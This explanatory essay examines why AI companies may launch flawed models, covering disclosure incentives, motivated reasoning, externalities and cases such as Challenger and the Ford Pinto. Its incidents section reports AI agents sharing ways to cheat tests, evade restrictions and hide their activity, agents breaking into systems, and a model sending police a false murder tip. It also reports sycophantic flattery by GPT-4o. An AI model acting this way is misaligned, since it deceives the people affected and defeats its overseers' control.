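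Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling, in which companies disclose because silence looks like bad news, can stop when the audience doesn't know whether a company has the information. A dishonest company that ran a safety test and got a terrible result can then pass for one that never ran the test.

Finally, the audience has to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. In theory, receivers should assume that a silent sender has the lowest number, which gives every sender with a higher number a reason to show it.

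In practice, senders disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so their guesses were too generous. On average, senders predicted these guesses accurately, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more. Receivers were therefore worse off for trusting silence, and it made sense for senders to withhold poor numbers.

The receivers trusted silent senders too much when they did not get repeated feedback about what those senders had been hiding. Users of AI rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what a company left out of its report. They may also be easier to mislead than the receivers, who at least knew that there was a number. Large business customers, who can question a supplier before they sign, are probably harder to mislead.

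### What AI companies publish

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They gave each of 13 companies a score out of 100, based on whether it published particular facts, such as its main sources of training data and the computing power it used. They asked companies to submit reports, collected the information themselves for six that did not, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

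The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so customers can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorized answers.

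Average scores had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this fall. The fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Five of the most important American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the index. If unravelling worked well, they would have disclosed more, because only the worst companies would keep quiet. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. This fits the idea that more demanding customers get more disclosure, although these companies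 may differ from the others in many other ways. The index measures openness rather than safety, so IBM's score doesn't show that its models are the safest.

### Choosing which results to show

A company can also mislead people by publishing only its best result. Chatbot Arena is a popular public ranking of AI models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes determine each model's score, on a scale like that of chess ratings.

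*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena had let a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the version they preferred. This could skew the ranking even though voters don't know which company made which answer. The Arena had not disclosed the policy, and its main beneficiaries in the period studied were Meta, Google and Amazon.

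Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, whose measured scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of the ten will on average score about 31 points above its true score. If the versions also differ in quality, the company gains more. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 100-point lead can expect to win about 64 per cent of games. The researchers also entered several private versions in the real Arena and confirmed that just a few could bring a large gain, even when the versions were identical or nearly so.

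Private testing is not dishonest in itself, since a company has to decide which version to release. But readers of the ranking did not know that any scores were missing, so they treated the best of several attempts as if it were the only one.

### Incidents that came out late

The delay before the public hears about an AI incident is the time a company takes to notice the incident plus the time it then takes to tell anyone. Only the second period involves information asymmetry. In several 2026 incidents, the dates separate the two periods at least roughly.

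| Incident | Began | Company knew | Others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Claude break-ins at three organisations | From April | 24 July | Notices to those affected from 27 July, public on 30 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August | Public on 9 September |

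DseWiki is a German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. According to CP24, researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. The agents had used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tests, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they did. When the moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backup copies.

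OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), the company explained that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. In a post that Gizmodo quoted, OpenAI also said that it was "past time for us to define standards".

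This explanation has some merit. No American law obliged OpenAI to report the incident. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the gravest within two. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the EU code that OpenAI signed don't cover this kind of event. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report, but did not say when.

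The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse for not answering a direct question. In July another group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, says that he and a colleague then asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three supporters of whistleblowers, adds that OpenAI disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Sam Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

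OpenAI has since disclosed cases voluntarily. On 16 September it published six reports from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will report such behaviour. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the law should require companies to disclose.

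Anthropic publicly disclosed its first three break-ins six days after finding them. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so it could probably have kept the matter quiet. This is good evidence against the view that companies always hide what they can. Unravelling may be part of the reason. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, when people were likely to ask whether other companies had had similar accidents. Anthropic may also have thought that the victims had a right to know. Disclosing early also let it present the facts in its own way, and its report lists several differences from OpenAI's case that favour Anthropic.

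Another disclosure went less smoothly. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about cases where Claude took actions it should not have, including submitting forms on real websites. More details of one case became public through the police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police first heard of it from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

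Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it withheld the organisations' names partly at their request. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. The complaint was fair even though the tip did no damage, because a less obvious fake could have wasted detectives' time, and only Anthropic could have warned them.

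We can't conclude from these cases that p is high, because we can list only the incidents that somebody found or a company disclosed, and nobody can count the rest. The German case was also unusually easy to trace, because the agents wrote on a public website and about half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

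## Cognitive bias: how companies misjudge their own conduct

Besides knowingly concealing a flaw, a company can misjudge it. Its managers can look at failed tests, sincerely conclude that the failures don't matter, and launch a product that costs the company more than the fix would have. The argument that ethical conduct is profitable assumes that companies foresee such losses. But in experiments, people tend to forecast whatever suits their side, even when they would earn more by being accurate.

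### Bias, lying and honest disagreement

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence in favor of the conclusion one wants, without noticing. A product manager who wants to launch may accept a passed test at once but ask whether the engineer ran a failed one properly. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who found that people reach the conclusions they want through ordinary reasoning, but that their motives influence which methods they use.

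*Overconfidence* is being surer than the evidence warrants. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) uses the term both for giving too high a probability to what one expects and for giving too narrow a range for an unknown number. A manager who puts the chance of a scandal at "9 to 11 per cent" after one round of tests is probably overconfident. An engineer who is certain of disaster probably is too, so overconfidence can also make a company too careful.

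The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick (2004) introduced the term *ethical fading* for cases where people stop noticing the moral side of a choice. At a meeting about launching a model, for example, staff might discuss dates, costs and legal exposure without mentioning the people the model could hurt. This can happen even when everyone there has correctly estimated the chance of getting caught.

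*Normalisation of deviance* happens when a group tolerates a fault for so long that it comes to treat the fault as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. She used "deviance" to mean a departure from what engineers had originally considered acceptable, even if the departure was legal and done openly.

Managers biased in these ways are not lying, because they believe their estimates and would give the directors the same ones in private as in public. Researchers can therefore distinguish bias from lying by asking managers for confidential estimates and paying them for accuracy.

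Bias is hard to distinguish from reasonable disagreement. Two competent engineers can read the same test results differently, and a bad outcome doesn't prove that the optimist was biased. Hindsight bias also makes past events look more predictable than they were. A pattern across many estimates is better evidence of bias. If the launch team's risk estimates are higher than the safety team's about as often as they are lower, the teams just disagree. If the launch team's estimates are nearly always lower, at least one team is probably biased, though the comparison doesn't show which.

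### The launch decision when managers are too optimistic

Suppose the true chance of discovery is now p = 0.3, with immediate discovery. The invented company's expected loss from launching with the flaw is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, so it should pay $40 million for the fix. But its managers believe that p is 0.1, so they expect to lose only $20 million. They launch the flawed model and think they have saved $20 million. Their decision leaves the company $20 million worse off on average and causes the $500 million of harm to society.

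Smaller errors could lead the managers to the same mistake. If they underestimated both the chance of discovery and the size of the loss by a fifth, they would multiply 0.24 by $160 million and get an expected loss of $38.4 million, just below the cost of the fix.

Bias also makes penalties less effective. Managers who know that p is 0.3 will fix the flaw if the loss exceeds about $133 million, but managers who believe that p is 0.1 will fix it only if the loss exceeds $400 million. Landeo and two co-authors found a similar effect in a model of lawsuits, where defendants who overrate their chances in court spend less on preventing accidents.

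A company that hides its test results does not want outsiders to learn the truth. The owners of this company would pay up to $20 million to correct their managers' estimate.

### Experiments on bias

Some of the best experiments on this subject set out to explain why people go to court when a settlement would be cheaper. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded, and then they tried to negotiate a settlement. A guess within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a dollar, and every $10,000 in the settlement was worth another dollar (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

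Some students learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side first made more self-serving guesses and were less likely to settle. The researchers assigned the roles at random and everyone read the same pages, so the difference must have come from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. AI managers nearly always read test results this way.

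The 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues used the same case with 49 pairs of business students. The motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by an average of $21,783, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When the researchers asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case first, the gap fell to $4,676 and only 4 per cent failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

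*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis shifted most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous. It is safer to conclude that the original experiment overstated the effect.

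A larger experiment, however, found a big difference between the predictions of students assigned to opposing sides. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading as a classroom exercise. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the defendant. Most had received their roles less than an hour earlier. Reminding some students to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

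Spamann doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for this bias, because other studies have found that it persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour its side. Perhaps people who have built a coherent story can't easily take it apart. If so, an AI company can't restore a product manager's neutrality by cancelling the launch bonus the day before the decision.

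Professionals show the bias too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm five difficult accounting problems. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time and the second group 21 per cent. The difference is modest and the cases were hypothetical. But the auditors had good reason to be strict, because they knew the study was about independence and bias and had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed in scandal.

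In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. After advising their clients, they gave the researchers a confidential valuation. They could earn a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of about $0.1 million, but these were on average $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

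The agents were also overconfident. In a third experiment with the same task, 57 per cent bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 per cent were that close.

The same pattern may exist outside the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side made self-serving choices about which other school districts were comparable. But Autor notes that the negotiators may have chosen their answers strategically, which would make this a bargaining tactic rather than a bias.

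### Research that did not hold up

Research on how to make people more honest has a worse record. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people lie less on a form if they sign it at the top before filling it in, rather than at the bottom afterward. Companies and governments could have made this change at almost no cost. In the paper's largest study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported how far they had driven.

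In 2020 the original authors and two colleagues published six further studies that failed to replicate the paper's laboratory results, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The insurance data then turned out to be fabricated, and the journal has retracted the paper. Data Colada, a group of researchers who check published data, says in *Clusterfake* that it doesn't know for sure who fabricated the data, but that Max Bazerman, who also worked on the auditor experiments, did not.

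Moral reminders have done little better. In a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task than students who recalled books they had read. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) coordinated a replication that found no such effect in its main analysis of 4,674 people at 19 laboratories. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that the journal that published the original has since added an expression of concern about whether its results can be replicated.

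These studies were about cheating, where people know they are misreporting, so their failure doesn't undermine the experiments on lawsuits and valuations, in which people believed their own estimates. But their failure, along with that of Spamann's reminder, gives companies less reason to hope that a pledge or a slogan on the wall will cure ethical fading.

The evidence still supports the claim that taking a side tends to distort people's private judgements, although the effect varies a good deal in size and is sometimes small. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case is the most promising remedy, but the evidence for it comes from 49 pairs of students, some of whom may have guessed what the researchers wanted.

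### From individual bias to company conduct

A company could in principle cancel out its employees' errors by averaging their opinions. In practice several things push the result in one direction.

Companies often give a project to the person who is most confident in it. Suppose the true value of p is 0.3, and five managers estimate it honestly, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the company puts the most optimistic of the five in charge, it will act on an estimate that averages about 0.18. This is below 0.2, the point at which the fix becomes worthwhile, so the company launches the flawed model even though none of the five is biased. Pessimists may also resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, which leaves the remaining staff more optimistic on average.

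Managers also soften bad news as they pass it up. If an engineer estimates p at 0.3 and each of three managers in turn reports a figure 30 per cent lower, the directors will receive an estimate of about 0.1. Each manager may believe they are correcting for the engineer's pessimism.

Finally, concerns that haven't been quantified are easy to overrule. An experienced tester's sense that something is wrong doesn't appear in the spreadsheet that shows the revenue from an early launch.

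### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. The rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold, and hot gas had escaped. Many people assumed that NASA managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan used NASA records and interviews to trace how engineers came to accept O-ring damage. They first found an O-ring damaged by gas in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, but they studied the problem, calculated that the joint it sealed had a safety margin, and classified the risk as acceptable. More damage followed on later flights. Each time the joint held, they became more confident that such damage was tolerable.

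The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers challenged them to prove that cold was the problem. The engineers had seen the worst damage on the coldest flight, but they had also seen damage on a warm one, and they couldn't quantify their concern. Thiokol's managers then overruled them. The engineers would have had a stronger case if they had also charted the flights without damage, nearly all of which were in warm weather.

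The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely the loss of a shuttle was. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Feynman couldn't tell whether the managers were trying to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or sincerely believed their figure because they had so little contact with the engineers.

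Vaughan argues that incentives also played a part, because pressure to launch had shaped what people at NASA considered normal. They could therefore take a terrible risk while following their own rules. She studied only one case, and she reconstructed it after the outcome was known, but the same thing could plausibly happen at an AI company. Suppose the invented company had skipped similar fixes on three earlier models, each with a 0.3 chance of discovery. The chance that nobody would have discovered any of them is 34 per cent. In that case, its managers could cite the lack of discoveries as evidence that p is low.

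### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The release departed from OpenAI's own Model Spec, its published standard for how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

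OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI now believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It launched the update because it trusted the test results and user data over the testers' impressions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

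A lack of information explains part of this. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had measured it in this model. Concealment is a poor explanation, because flattery of hundreds of millions of people was almost certain to be noticed, and it was noticed within a few days.

OpenAI may instead have deliberately accepted some harm in return for growth, since people enjoy flattery and keep using a chatbot they enjoy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But if it had knowingly chosen flattery, it would probably not have abandoned it within three days, unless it had badly misjudged the reaction.

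The remaining explanation, a mistake of judgement, is the most likely. Users' ratings helped to train the model, and OpenAI also used such ratings to compare versions in its user trial. If people reward flattery, both the training and the trial favour it, so good trial results could not show that the model was free of it. The testers' unease was the only signal that didn't depend on users' approval.

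Testers' vague unease can be valuable evidence. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of bad updates but only 20 per cent of good ones. When they say that something feels off, the chance that the update is bad rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A one-in-four chance of a public withdrawal would have justified another week of testing.

The public record doesn't show whether this mistake was also a bias. OpenAI's staff may have trusted the user trial because they wanted to launch, or because they trusted numbers in general. If they had also launched an update that had poor numbers but happy testers, that would suggest they favoured whichever evidence supported a launch. The account is also OpenAI's own, and the company has an interest in presenting the failure as an honest mistake. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's earlier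 explanation "paper thin" and says ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before this update. If so, withdrawing the update did not solve the whole problem.

OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. This is a sensible remedy for trusting only what one can measure.

### Studies of AI practitioners and managers

Researchers have begun to look for these effects in decisions about AI. UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes four experiments by Sam Kirshner and Jessica Lawson with more than 400 people. Participants read about a company and decided how to trade an AI system's performance against fairness or explainability. Some read that the company was striving to become a leader and one of the largest firms in its field, while others read that it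 wanted to maintain its position as a well-regarded firm.

People with the growth goal were more willing to compromise on ethics. Kirshner and Lawson call this *unethical pro-organisational behaviour*, meaning wrongdoing to benefit the organisation rather than oneself. People with this goal also thought it less important for the company's AI system to be inclusive and avoid unfair discrimination. This looks like ethical fading, since the goal changed what people thought mattered as well as what they chose. But they may have been guessing what such a company would want from them. Kirshner and Lawson also suggest that early compromises make later ones easier, but short experiments with imaginary companies can't establish what happens over years of real work.

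The interviews in *Beyond the Algorithm* are closer to real work, though they cover only nine practitioners. Some said their intention to design responsibly weakened over time because policies were vague and development was fast. They often had to justify attention to fairness to colleagues focused on deadlines and budgets. This weakening resembles normalisation of deviance, but it could equally be a rational response to employers who reward speed. Neither study measured whether managers underestimate the chance of being caught, which is the error that matters in the launch decision.

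### Whether markets remove biased companies

An economist might reply that a company that keeps misjudging its risks will lose money, and that better-run rivals will replace it. This is partly true. OpenAI reversed its update within days because users could see what was wrong and complain.

But markets correct errors much more slowly when punishment is rare. If ten biased companies each launched a flawed model without fixing it, at p = 0.3 about seven would escape discovery and end up $40 million ahead of a careful rival, while three would be caught and end up $160 million behind it. An investor who looked only at the most profitable companies would find biased managers running all of them. AI companies also launch major models too rarely for luck to even out quickly.

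Optimism can also be profitable. In one model that Landeo reviews, litigants who overestimate the strength of their case gain a bargaining advantage because they can credibly refuse low offers. Similarly, an AI founder who sincerely underestimates the risks may find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Investors might tolerate an occasional expensive mistake in return for these advantages. Even if the market eventually drives such a company out, the harm will already have happened.

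### Telling bias from incentives

A second objection is that "bias" is just a euphemism for incentives. On this view, the product manager finds the failed tests unconvincing because the manager's bonus depends on the launch. If the company changed the bonus, the belief would change too.

The valuation experiment is evidence against this. Moore and colleagues paid some agents a flat fee, gave others a share in their client's result, and offered the rest the prospect of future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the agents' confidential valuations, which favoured the client in all three groups, even though agents on a flat fee could gain only by being accurate. But the experiment had only 56 agents, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

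Incentives still matter, because they determine which side people are on. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the phrase "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals who are often unaware of it. Distinguishing bias from incentives is useful because the remedies differ. A larger fine will deter managers who understand the risk and profit from ignoring it, but it has much less effect on managers who believe the risk doesn't apply to them. A company or an outside researcher could use several tests to tell which kind of manager they are dealing with.

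| Test | If managers are biased | If managers understand the risk but gain by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confidential estimates and pay for accuracy | Estimates stay low | Estimates rise above the official figure |
| Ask them in confidence about the same failure in a rival's model | They consider it more serious than their own | They consider the two equally serious |
| Show the results to reviewers who don't know whose model it is | Reviewers see more risk than managers admit even in confidence | Reviewers agree with the managers' confidential estimates |
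| Raise the managers' personal penalty | They launch in most cases anyway | They fix the flaw once the penalty is high enough |

Companies could also compare past forecasts with what happened, but this takes a long time. Suppose managers put p at 0.1 before each of ten launches, and outsiders discovered a flaw after only one of them or none. That would happen about 15 per cent of the time even if the true p were 0.3, so it wouldn't show that the managers had judged well. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the sycophantic one came to light, so at that rate it would need two years to collect ten forecasts.

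## When the company calculates correctly and others bear the harm

A company can estimate every risk accurately and still choose an option that does more harm than good, because most of the damage falls on other people.

### Private and social cost-benefit analysis

A *private cost-benefit analysis* adds up a decision's gains and costs for the company. A *social cost-benefit analysis* adds them up for everyone, including people who have never dealt with the company. The two analyses of the invented company's launch decision differ.

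| Item | Company's own analysis | Analysis that counts everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the flaw | Costs $40 million | Probably costs less, since rivals gain some of the sales the company loses |
| Harm from the flaw | Counts only through the $200 million loss if outsiders find out | Costs $500 million |
| Fines and compensation | A cost | No net cost, because someone else receives the money |
| Earlier access for users | Counts as far as users pay for it | Counts in full |

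If p is 0.3 and the flaw is discovered immediately, managers who judge the risk correctly expect to lose $60 million without the fix, so they pay for it. The fix also benefits society overall, unless early access is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to users. But anything that brings the company's expected loss below $40 million will change its decision without making the flaw any less harmful.

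A social analysis can favor launching sooner. If the model helped doctors catch cancers early, a three-month delay could harm patients more than the flaw would, and a company might wait too long because it collected only a small part of the benefit. A social total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A launch could pass the test because millions of users each save a little time, even though it badly hurts a few hundred bystanders, who probably wouldn't accept that trade.

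### Victims who are not customers

Now suppose that the flaw hurts bystanders instead of users. Half of the $200 million loss came from customers leaving. These customers now have no complaint about the product and stay, so L falls to $100 million and the expected loss to $30 million. The company launches the flawed model and expects to be $10 million better off, although the harm is still $500 million. It would fix the flaw only if p were above 0.4. Even $100 million may overstate the loss, and therefore how profitable ethical conduct is, since Karpoff and colleagues found that polluters lose little beyond their legal penalties.

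### Losses that arrive late

In the earlier case of harmed customers and the full $200 million loss, suppose that the scandal breaks after three years and the company discounts at 20 per cent a year. The discount factor is 1/1.2³, or about 0.58, so the expected loss is worth about $35 million today and the company skips the fix. At 10 per cent, the expected loss would be worth about $45 million and the company would pay for the fix. The company skips the fix at discount rates above about 14.5 per cent.

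Managers of large companies may behave as if they discounted at 20 per cent, though few of the companies would admit to it. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them at listed American companies, for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*. They found that 78 per cent would give up economic value to report smoother earnings, though most of these would give up only a little. To meet an earnings target, 80 per cent would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent would delay a new project even if that lost a little value. Safety testing is easy to cut in the same way, because nobody outside the company notices the cut that quarter.

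The executives were answering hypothetical questions, but they had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were. Later research looked at what companies actually do. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that research and capital spending grew more slowly in quarters when more of a chief executive's shares became free to sell. Boards had usually set those dates years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to be a response to the company's current prospects.

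The economist Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism is a large problem. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he pointed out that critics had complained about it for decades, and that if they were right, corporate profits should have suffered by now. Instead profits were high, and investors were willing to finance young companies that lost money. His argument fits AI well, since the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI in the trillions don't rest on this year's earnings. In an AI company, then, short-termism is more likely to come from a manager's bonus or plans to leave than from impatient shareholders.

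### Losses the company cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the whole $200 million is compensation that a court would order the company to pay at once, and the company owns only $120 million. Its expected loss is 0.3 × $120 million, or $36 million, so it again skips the fix. The expected loss would be the same if the award were $2 billion.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court orders *judgment proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such a person takes too little care and may take up an activity that isn't worth its risks. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

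The invented company needs about $133 million in assets before the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make it fix the flaw. Large AI developers such as Anthropic own far more than that and could pay for any ordinary accident. But the winning bid for Character.AI's platform was a little over $32 million, well below that threshold. No company could pay for the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic warns of in its prospectus. The judgment-proof problem is therefore worst for small companies and for very large disasters. Limited liability adds to the problem, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however much damage the company does.

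### When a fine becomes a price

A fine that is too small can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled over the following weeks and stayed high even after the centres dropped the fine.

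One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting, but once there was a fine, they saw lateness as a service they could buy. Another is that parents hadn't known how the centre would react to lateness, and they learned from the $3 fine that nothing very bad would happen. Ten centres is a small sample, and a fine of $100 would surely have made parents punctual.

The people in a company feel guilt, even if the company itself does not. An engineer at the invented company might refuse to skip a safety test that the law requires. But if the finance department lists the likely fine as a $30 million launch cost, the same engineer may come to see the test as one expense among others.

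Some economists would reply that a penalty can acceptably act as a price if it is high enough. If a company had to pay for all $500 million of harm and still wanted to launch, the launch would presumably be worth more than the harm. But if only three in ten violations are detected, each penalty would have to be about $1.7 billion ($500 million divided by 0.3) for the expected penalty to equal the harm.

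### The Ford Pinto

The best-known example of a company trading lives for money is the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank sat behind the rear axle. In 1972, another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The Pinto burst into flames, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million to punish Ford. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million.

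People often cite a Ford memo as proof that the company decided to let its customers burn. The memo compared the cost of a safety change, $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, with the value of preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned vehicles. With each death valued at $200,000, the benefits came to $49.5 million and the costs to about $137 million.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor, showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that most of this story is wrong. Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule. The memo dealt with fuel leaks when cars roll over, not with rear-end collisions, and it covered cars and light trucks across the American industry. The $200,000 figure came from the regulator. The memo also left out what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits.

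The famous memo was therefore closer to a social cost-benefit analysis than a private one, since it counted deaths as a cost whether or not Ford would pay for them. Its weakness was the low value it put on a life. With the other figures unchanged, the safety change would have been worthwhile if each death had been valued at about $690,000 or more, which is roughly $5 million in today's money. The US Department of Transportation now values a life at more than $13 million.

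Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford. The California Court of Appeal described evidence that the crash-test results had reached the officials who approved production. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, testified that management went ahead to save the cost of the fixes. In April 1971, managers at a product review discussed a report on how much Ford would save by deferring even minimal fixes. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of the one that hit the Grays' Pinto. The court had to read the evidence in the victims' favour, so its account is the strongest version of the case against Ford. Even so, this evidence is a much better example of a private analysis than the memo is.

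*Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports Schwartz's finding that the Pinto's overall fatality rate was 8.7 per cent below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below in 1976. For deaths in rear-end fires, however, a Ford analysis put the Pinto's rate about a fifth above that of other small cars. That comparison is rough, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back.

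### Meta's scam advertising

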